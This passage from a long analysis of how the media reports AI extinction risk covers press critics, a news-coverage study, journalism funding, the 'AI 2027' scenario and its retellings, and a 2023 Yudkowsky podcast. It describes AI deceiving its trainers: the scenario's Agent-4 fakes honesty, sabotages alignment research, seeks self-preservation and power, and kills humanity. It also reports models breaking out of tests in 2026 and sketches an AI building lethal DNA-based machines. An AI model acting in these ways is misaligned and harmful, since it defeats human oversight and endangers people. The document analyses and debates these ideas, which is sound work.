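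The other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts shared a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's enormous reach is no evidence that he is more credible than Sharma or Hinton. This is hard to reconcile with the article's opening, which describes the response as a case of "the wisdom of crowds", because crowds are wise only when their members judge independently, and people in a cascade copy each other.

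Politicians responded quickly. According to Lichtenberg, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the US has a federal regulator, though Sanders had called for safeguards before Coxon resigned. The effect on the public is harder to establish, because none of the autumn polls described earlier repeated a question from just before the resignation.

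### Critics who want different things from the press

Bode complains that reporters repeated the industry's own hype. He shares the common view that talk of extinction flatters AI products and distracts from present harms, and adds that such talk helps bring about laws that protect the largest companies. Tenbarge similarly describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called the coverage a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and says that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence".

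Jones has a point about the numbers. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and an interviewer should ask which steps it rests on and what would lower it. But Bode and Jones overstate the lack of evidence. Bode writes that Coxon and others provided "zero evidence", and Jones writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The summer's break-outs are evidence that developers can't always contain their models, although they fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone. AI systems already do some of the work of developing their successors, under human direction.

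The charge of marketing is stronger against the companies than against Coxon. The Associated Press notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any equity, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up the Anthropic shares, but criticised him for addressing his main call to action to other AI researchers. Whether someone gains or loses money by giving a warning doesn't show whether the warning is correct.

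Bode also points to a Fox News interview in which Coxon praised Donald Trump's dealmaking and agreed that climate doomsday scenarios were overplayed. Bode thinks this makes Coxon an unreliable narrator. Coxon's answers may reflect how he weighs scientific evidence, but Hubinger and Marks reached similar conclusions about AI, and their statements don't depend on his views on climate.

*The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) makes a nearly opposite complaint. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the existential-risk movement and is now one of its harshest critics, wants reporters to take the danger seriously. Torres thinks superintelligence could well end the human species, even if developers align it, because many of the people building it want posthumans to replace biological humans. The article sets out seven questions that every journalist covering the subject should be able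 to answer. The first is what TESCREAL means. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that these ideologies share a vision of posthumans spreading through the universe, and that the companies racing to build superintelligence grew out of them.

This history helps a reporter explain why people who fear AI also build it, and where the term "existential risk" came from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and defined it to include events that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Torres describes this as anything that prevents a cosmic posthuman utopia, a hostile reading with some basis in Bostrom's writing about the far future. Torres also goes too far in tracing every major company in the AI race directly to the movement,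 since Meta began as a social network. Knowing where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. A reporter could explain TESCREAL perfectly and still be unable to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off.

Hugh Linehan (2026) argues in his Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". This is fair, but reporters have no settled answer to give on the largest question. They could still report which parts are settled. It is a fact that a model broke out of a test, and a reporter can check the technical details. Whether a much stronger model would resist its operators is disputed, and a reporter can name the people on each side and the step they disagree about.

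Of the three critics, Bode wants less space for extinction, Torres wants the same space with more about ideology, and Linehan wants help deciding whom to believe. The New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman made a complaint closer to Linehan's as a guest on *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, from the public radio programme On the Media. According to the programme's summary, some stories maximise AI's power and others minimise it, and people on both sides risk misunderstanding the technology.

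The researchers who replied in public mostly defended the warning and said less about how the press reported it. Marks called Coxon's thread "very worth reading", and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, described Coxon's account as "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Their replies support a limited defence of the press. The news was that people inside a leading AI company believed their work might kill everyone and were willing to say so publicly. That was true and important, and the public could not have learned it from the press if reporters had waited for proof of the danger. But this defence fits the first day's coverage better than that of the following weeks, when reporters had time to ask how the catastrophe was supposed to happen.

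### What newspapers covered before 2026

One month of extinction stories is weak evidence of what newspapers usually cover. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected all the English-language articles about AI they could download from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify harms in these 31,252 articles, and it found at least one in 12,385 of them, or about 40%. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories, and its choices closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

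The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned a harm in four of the categories. One article could mention several.

| Country | Inequality, jobs, culture and environment | Misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
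| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

Misuse was the most common category of harm in four countries, and social and environmental harm was the most common in the United States and South Africa. Loss of control falls mainly under another category, the safety failures and limitations of AI systems. This category appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the two highest shares. It also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, so extinction must have made up less than a fifth of American coverage of AI harms. Coverage in these years does not support Bode's fear that doomsday stories crowd out everything else, though coverage in September 2026 may support it more.

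American outlets covered different AI risks depending on their political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse in 43.1% of articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. Left-leaning outlets mentioned social and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of articles compared with 25.7%. Both groups mentioned misinformation about equally often.

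Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they often meant something different by it. They reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman after facial recognition software misidentified her. A poll could therefore show that conservatives and liberals are equally worried about biased AI even though they have read about opposite biases.

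When covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets focused on what AI does badly, while right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous capabilities, including the chance that AI might wipe out humanity. However, only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles (5.8%) came from right-leaning outlets. The researchers also could not download most of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so the results describe free news better than subscription newspapers.

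### Who trains and pays AI reporters

Few newsrooms can afford to train a reporter for months in how AI works, and charities pay for some of that training. The best known of these charities, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, teaches early-career journalists about AI and pays them to work for up to a year in newsrooms such as Time magazine's. It also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is one of three journalists who Torres says know the movement's history.

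The main objection to Tarbell is that its donors have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research and advocacy. Readers of a story about extinction risk don't expect people who already believe in that risk to have helped pay the reporter. Tarbell says that donors have no influence over stories, and the host newsrooms edit their fellows' work. This guards against a donor killing or ordering an article, but does less to prevent subtler effects, such as on which reporters apply, what the training emphasises and which subjects get a full-time reporter. An independent reviewer could test for these by comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues in the same newsroom, counting factual errors and checking whether each article includes the best objection to its main claim.

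The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit in Washington, also trains journalists, but its courses and the investigations it supports concentrate on how companies and governments use AI now. Its trainees are better prepared to examine a hiring algorithm than to question Hubinger about his 10% figure.

AI companies fund journalism as well. In 2023 OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and it pays several publishers to use their articles. Axios, which reported that Coxon had given up his Anthropic equity, announced in January 2025 that OpenAI would fund its expansion into four more cities. Most of this money pays for local reporting or for newsrooms to use AI, and little of it pays for coverage of AI companies. But a publisher that depends on an AI company has a reason to criticize it less, just as a fellow whose salary comes from worried donors has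 a reason to take their worry seriously.

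## One scenario in several formats: "AI 2027" as report, podcast, newspaper story and video

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published the scenario *AI 2027* on a website in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a company could build AI far more capable than people by the end of 2027 and then lose control of it. The scenario has reached the public in enough formats, from a long report to short clips, that comparing them shows what each one keeps of the original.

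### The story and the forecasts behind it

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Alexander, the blogger whose list of p(doom) estimates Rethink Priorities used, rewrote the others' drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

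In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September a successor, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain wants its systems to be honest, but in training it can check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 learns to look honest while caring mostly about succeeding at its tasks. Collectively, its copies also try to stay in operation and gain influence, an example of instrumental convergence. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, and a whistleblower tells the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

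From there, "AI 2027" splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins over officials and generals with excellent advice, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the committee slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful AI.

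A careful reader therefore gets all five steps of the argument about losing control, joined into one example. But like the tale of the rogue drone, the story can't show that the steps are likely, and someone who rejects the third step will say that Agent-4 would not have turned out that way. Extra detail also makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when each one was unlikely.

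The title "AI 2027" gave many people the wrong idea of the dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of several research supplements, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027. The forecasters' estimates, after allowing for things their models left out, were later.

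| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

"AI 2027" uses 2027 because its authors considered it the most likely single year. The most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 85% chance of being wrong.

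At launch, *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast with "Sort of no". It gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the others' as later, and suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The team didn't add a note to the top of the AI 2027 website explaining that 2027 was not their median until November 2025, when they did so "to prevent misunderstandings".

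They also wrote that their goal was accuracy, not exhortation. Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". An accurate forecast can also wake people up, but an author who wants that effect has a reason to leave an early date in the title.

### What each version kept

The table compares the report with three retellings.

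| | Report | Dwarkesh Podcast | New York Times column | 80,000 Hours video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 15,000 words, plus supplements | About three hours | About 1,300 words | About 34 minutes |
| Audience | About a million visitors in the first weeks | Followers of a technology podcast | The paper's readers, and those of reprints | More than 10 million views |
| Causal steps | All five | All five | Mainly the first | All five, simplified |
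| Uncertainty | Stated often, with medians in a supplement | Discussed by the guests | Dates firmer than the forecasts | A general warning, no medians |
| Slowdown ending | In full | Discussed | Left out | Summarised |
| Objections | Some, voiced by characters | Many, from the host | Two, from a critic and the columnist | Several, mostly about timing |

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander when the scenario came out. He asked, for example, why AI models that had memorised so much had made so few discoveries, which is a serious objection to the scenario's first step. The interview takes three hours, but that length lets listeners hear an author answer an objection and the host then reject the answer, which no other version offered.

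In the New York Times, Kevin Roose described how AI that writes code could go on to do AI research and then improve itself. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is a Malaysian reprint of his column. Roose quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Roose also doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they would need. Both objections are fair, and readers of the column met them sooner than readers of the report. But Roose wrote that the forecasters expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years, although Lifland's median for the coding milestone alone was five years away. He also stopped the story in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue, so his readers did not learn that AI 2027 also has an ending in which people keep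 control.

The Times also helped the scenario reach the White House. In May 2025 its columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, under the headline "An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse". Later that month Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance about AI. "I'm worried about this stuff," Vance replied, adding that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's committee faces the same dilemma in the scenario, so Vance may have got the concern there. He may equally have had it already, since politicians in Washington discuss competition with China constantly. His answer doesn't show whether he thinks a company could end up with an AI like Agent-4, on which the rest of the story depends.

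The 80,000 Hours video *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) reached by far the most people. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, covers the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese spies, the vote and both endings. He explains misalignment better than most news reports do. He says that developers train a system on how it behaves, so a system that behaves well in tests may only be pretending, much as a job applicant may claim to love the company when they just want to be paid.

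The video changes some details. In the report, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Floyd describes "major protests across the US" and tells viewers that the jobs at risk are "probably yours". He says Agent-0 has a hundred times the computing power of GPT-4, but by the report's figures it has fifty times. He softens the first ending, saying that the final AI "doesn't go out of its way to wipe out humanity", whereas in the report it kills people on purpose. More importantly, he says early on that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people choose differently. "AI 2027" treats the first ending as the more plausible one, but presents it as one of many possible futures.

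Floyd later says that events are very unlikely to play out exactly as "AI 2027" describes, and he plays clips of critics. One calls the easy success of alignment in the second ending a fantasy. Another thinks AGI is at least a decade away, and a third expects the last stages to take longer. Floyd then tells viewers that these experts disagree only about when a "wild future" will arrive. That is true of some of them, but Floyd chose which critics to include, and none of them disputes that a trained system would develop goals of its own. A viewer could finish the video able to state the argument without knowing the main objection to its third step.

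80,000 Hours seems to have noticed something similar about its own videos. It introduced a later one by writing that its first two had been "circling around the central message" and that it wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

### A physicist's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long attack on the forecasting model. The critique objects above all to the assumption that AI progress might be "superexponential", because that assumption strongly affects the model's results.

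One version of the model extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this length was doubling every few months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. On this assumption, AI would be able to complete tasks of any length by the end of 2028.

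The starting point therefore hardly affects the forecast, which means the model makes little use of evidence about AI. Suppose a superhuman coder must manage tasks that take a person ten working years, which was Lifland's middle estimate. In March 2025 the best AI could reliably do 15-minute tasks, and in the model it would take about 37 months to reach ten-year tasks. If the AI could have done only 15-second tasks, which are sixty times shorter, it would have needed about 41 months. With steady doublings, the same difference would add more than two years.

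Lifland had checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He had already revised the model in May, moving the median from 2027 to 2029 in the task-length version and from 2028 to 2030 in a more complex version. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland defended publishing a flawed model by saying that the scenario's dates needed some justification and that people such as titotal could then criticise it. This is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify the confidence readers placed in it. titotal was most worried about people who based life decisions on the model.

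Other writers disagreed about how much a flawed model is worth. *The practical value of flawed models* praised titotal's post and described an earlier private run of the code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because it looked suspect. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but said it demanded too close a fit with past data. The team's own contributors disagreed as well. FutureSearch, whose median was 2033, explained why it expected later dates in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*.

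In December 2025 the forecasters admitted two more mistakes. A bug in the code had made the more complex model's median about nine months too early. For eight months, a graph on the main website had also shown a curve that the model did not produce, so people who read only the main page saw the wrong curve.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%. They also conceded that the chapter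 "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing pools its AI companies' research in mid-2026, had not happened. They may have graded their own work leniently, but the predictions were specific enough for anyone to check.

The next table follows the two lead forecasters. The milestones differ because the authors changed them.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
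| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI can do all coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI can do all coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | AI can do all AI research | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last row shows a bigger change than the dates suggest, because doing all AI research is harder than doing all the coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

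Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 times the old pace from AI's contribution alone. That figure is five months ahead of the scenario.

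The figure is less solid than its place in the forecast suggests. METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence that extra computing power doesn't explain the change. In Lifland and colleagues' own model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Such a surprising result could mean that the model underestimated the pace of progress or that the measurement is wrong. They lean towards the first explanation, and several other methods they tried also pointed to 2027 or mid-2028.

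Well-informed people still disagree about AI timelines. In late November Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement, while Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel, who had pressed the authors hard in 2025, had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

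### Who could have heard about the changes

The authors added dated corrections to the text on the *AI 2027* website, where returning readers could find them. The New York Times column came out before any of these corrections. The video appeared two months after Lifland's first revision, but Floyd does not mention the revision. YouTube lets users edit a video's description but not replace its footage, so anyone who watches the video today sees the forecast as it stood in July 2025. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) linked to pages by the authors, and a determined viewer could have reached their updates from there, though probably few did.

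People who followed a programme regularly had a better chance. Listeners to the Dwarkesh Podcast heard Kokotajlo give his current view in November 2026. Subscribers to the 80,000 Hours podcast could hear him interviewed in August about his team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a proposal for an international slowdown rather than a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Good journalism can reach the rest of the public. In a popular article, 凤凰网 gave the range around METR's estimate, said that the 80% was a guess and mentioned the missing evidence.

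A viewer who learned in July 2025 that AI would take over AI research in 2027, and missed every later revision, holds the same date as Kokotajlo did in November 2026. But Kokotajlo reached that date after first moving his forecast to 2029, as he corrected errors and weighed new evidence. The viewer couldn't say what the evidence was, and would not know if it changed again next month.

### What ten million views can teach

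80,000 Hours expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but it had 178,000 by the third day. In a review of its video programme, the organisation put the cost at about $50,000 and 450 hours of staff time, or 11 cents for each hour people spent watching.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried in 2025 to compare AI safety channels in this way. Their estimate, Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranks them by "quality-adjusted viewer-minute, per dollar spent". The writer of *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* gives the formula:

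Quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the minutes people watched, and the last three are judgements about who watched, how faithfully the video conveys the ideas and how well its message fits the cause. Dividing by cost gives the ranking. Before the quality adjustments, viewing cost about 50 cents an hour. The *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents an hour, so it got more than four times as much viewing per dollar.

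Attention this cheap is useful to anyone with a message, but none of these terms measures whether viewers learned anything. A video that millions of the right people watched would score highly under the formula even if none of them could explain it afterwards. A sceptical video that set out the best objections to the five steps would presumably lose marks for its message, however much it taught. Abramovitch and Chen chose video partly because its numbers are easy to get, but the numbers YouTube provides don't measure understanding.

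Total viewing time also doesn't show which parts of the video people watched. The 80,000 Hours figures suggest that the average view lasted less than half the video. If the video had eight million views when the organisation calculated its cost of 11 cents per hour watched, watching half of it each time would have come to over two million hours and cost about $250,000. The reported $50,000 and 450 hours of work are unlikely to add up to that much. The slowdown ending and the critics come in roughly the last third, so many viewers must have seen the AI get out of control but stopped watching before hearing any disagreement.

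Even viewers who stayed may have learned something the makers did not intend. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours launch post felt "some dread" and a sense that nothing could be done, and worried that young viewers would feel this more strongly. The commenter compared the video to claims that climate change will kill everyone by 2030.

Shorter videos leave even less room. Chana and Floyd explain in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel also has Instagram and TikTok accounts. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, so a one-minute video could state each of the five steps in a sentence or two, with no time left for objections. It could instead properly explain one step and one objection to it, but a viewer would need to see several such videos in a sensible order, and the apps' feeds determine what comes next.

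Safety groups have begun to pay for more of this work. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, used the figure of 120 minutes per dollar to promote a fellowship that would pay 20 video creators to make AI safety videos full time for three months. It called the fellowship "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". Technology companies also pay popular creators, usually to show off AI products to their followers. Both kinds of payment can affect what a creator leaves out, as with the money behind AI reporters.

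American consumer-protection rules require creators to disclose when a company has paid them to recommend a product. The rules mostly don't cover creators paid to argue that AI will kill everyone, or that such fears are nonsense, because an opinion about policy isn't a product. Viewers are therefore less likely to learn about these payments, though a creator can still name the funder in the first few seconds, before most viewers leave.

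## Long interviews: a 2023 podcast and a 2026 documentary

An interview of an hour or more has time for the objections that short videos leave out, but the interviewer has to know which ones to raise. Podcast hosts and film-makers often learn about AI risk in public, by questioning an expert, and they have a few seconds to decide whether to challenge an answer.

### Two cryptocurrency hosts meet Eliezer Yudkowsky

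Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, they interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for an hour and 38 minutes in the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They had planned to begin with ChatGPT and end with what AI would mean for cryptocurrency, but dropped the ending because it seemed pointless if everyone was about to die. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams told listeners to skip the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims but did not know enough to disagree with any of them.

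The hosts knew markets well, so Yudkowsky drew an analogy from them. He pointed out that an ordinary investor can't tell when the price of Microsoft shares is wrong, because the price already reflects everything the investor knows. A superintelligence, he argued, would have the same advantage over all of humanity on every subject.

He covered all five steps of the argument about losing control, though unevenly. He thought very powerful AI might be three or fifteen years away and declined to be more precise. He spent much longer on alignment, arguing that nobody knows how to give a system a chosen goal. On the third step, instrumental convergence, he said little more than that an AI would not hate people, who are "made of atoms that it can use for something else". He also said that a clever system would hide its intentions, and that developers could not learn from their first serious mistake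 because it would kill them. As an example of how AI could kill everyone, he described one that emails orders to laboratories that make DNA, pays somebody to mix what arrives in the post, and so builds microscopic machines that spread through the air.

Adams asked several questions on behalf of his ten-year-old self. One was why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, which is close to a serious objection to the fourth step. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to build a good one. Adams repeated this to check that he had understood, then changed the subject. A better-informed host could have asked whether the AI has to be good in every respect, since a flawed system might still report that another is copying itself to a hidden server.

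By the end, Adams could probably have stated the steps of the argument, but not said which one an informed opponent would deny. That is one of the four questions that test understanding. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal diagnosis and sensibly asked which other doctors to consult. Yudkowsky named some people, including the researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. He added that opposing views are easy to find, but that few survive a few minutes of cross-examination by someone who knows which points to challenge. Nobody had cross-examined Yudkowsky's own view in that way during the hour-and-a-half interview.

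### What an alignment researcher would have challenged

A month later, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, gave Yudkowsky's claims that cross-examination in writing. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* goes through the interview in order and answers the claims he disagreed with. The table compares some of his objections with how the hosts reacted to the same claims.

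| Yudkowsky's claim | What the hosts did next | Pope's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Possible minds vary enormously, and all humans occupy one tiny corner of the range | Adams asked why alignment is so difficult | The minds that people could soon build vary far less, and they learn mostly from human writing |
| Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things | Adams restated the claim | Evolution shaped how people learn, whereas training directly shapes what an AI has learned |
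| A system that learns to predict people might come to like strange, easily predicted imitations of them | Hoffman asked about venture capital | A system can predict text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to |
| Optimists lack the suspicious habits of computer-security experts | Hoffman compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up* | Hackers adapt to each new defence, but training has no hacker looking for its flaws |
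| Programs that play Go went from professional level to beating the world champion in about a year | Adams asked how Yudkowsky planned to keep fighting | Single skills can improve suddenly, but general ability improves more smoothly |

Some of these objections have held up better than others. Pope expected existing methods to keep improving without a new breakthrough, and AI has since advanced a great deal using methods descended from them. But he was also reassured that attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules came from its users, not from ChatGPT itself. That is less reassuring after the break-outs of summer 2026, which came from the models themselves.

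### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky relied heavily on the comparison with evolution. For millions of generations, natural selection favoured only leaving more copies of one's genes. Yet humans didn't know about genes until scientists discovered them, and many chose to have sex without having children once they could. They also evolved a taste for sugar, salt and fat, which helped their ancestors survive and now makes them want ice cream. Yudkowsky argued that if so much selection for such a simple target did not produce creatures that want the target, training an AI to score well will not produce one that wants what its trainers want. It may behave well in training and do something quite different in a new environment, as humans did. He told the hosts that this was the obvious thing to expect, "because why wouldn't it?" The hosts did not discuss that question, although it was the right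 one to discuss.

Pope answered that the comparison matches up the wrong parts. Genes set up a brain's ability to learn, much as a programmer's code sets up an AI's. Experience then changes the connections in the brain, much as training changes the numbers inside the AI. Evolution could change only the genes, and every child had to learn its skills and values from scratch, whereas developers change what the AI has learned.

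On this view, a prehistoric hunter who liked gazelle meat and an office worker who likes ice cream are two separate learners, rather than one trained system in two environments. Each came to like the food that their brain rewarded them for eating, which is unsurprising and doesn't suggest that a single AI will change its behaviour once it leaves training. Pope adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it, whereas an AI will encounter human values throughout its training. His lesson from the ice cream example is not to reward an AI for bad actions.

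This is a strong objection to the ice cream example, but much of the original problem remains. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customer ratings, and customers rate flattering answers higher. Pope would say that the company rewarded flattery and got flattery, while Yudkowsky would say that it aimed at helpfulness and got something else. Both descriptions fit, and the company has the same fault to fix either way. Pope concedes that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, especially because developers often use a second AI system to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

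Despite Pope's objections, he and Yudkowsky both think that training a system to maximise a score will generally not make it want to maximise that score. Yudkowsky expects the system to end up with desires that no human would recognise, while Pope expects it to have habits like those that earned rewards in training, many of them learned from people. Their main disagreement is about how far those habits would last in a much more capable system that faces situations its trainers never imagined. Neither had direct evidence about such a system in 2023.

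Yudkowsky first responded that the post was rather long. He was also surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience instead of his written work. Pope replied that he had answered the written work seven months earlier, and that the earlier post had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day. The spoken version of an argument is worth checking because far more people hear it than read the written one.

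But speech is harder to check. Yudkowsky contrasted humans, who learn throughout life, with AI that doesn't get smarter as it runs. Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't improve as they train, and spent several paragraphs showing that they do. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant a finished model, which doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope corrected the post and disagreed with that claim too. Pope, a specialist who could replay the recording, had missed the ambiguity, so the two hosts, who heard the sentence once, had little chance of catching it.

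Bankless later invited Hanson, for an episode called *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. He discussed Yudkowsky's assumptions, whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, and what would happen in a world with many AIs. Inviting him was right, but the two guests appeared weeks apart, so neither could answer the other. The episode titles contradicted each other on whether everyone would die, and a listener who heard both episodes still had to work out whom to believe.

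### A week of preparation

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander about "AI 2027", prepares for about a week before each conversation. In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) explains that for a historian or a scientist, he reads the guest's books and papers and notes down questions. Preparing for an interview about AI is harder because there is often no textbook, so he first has to find out what to read.

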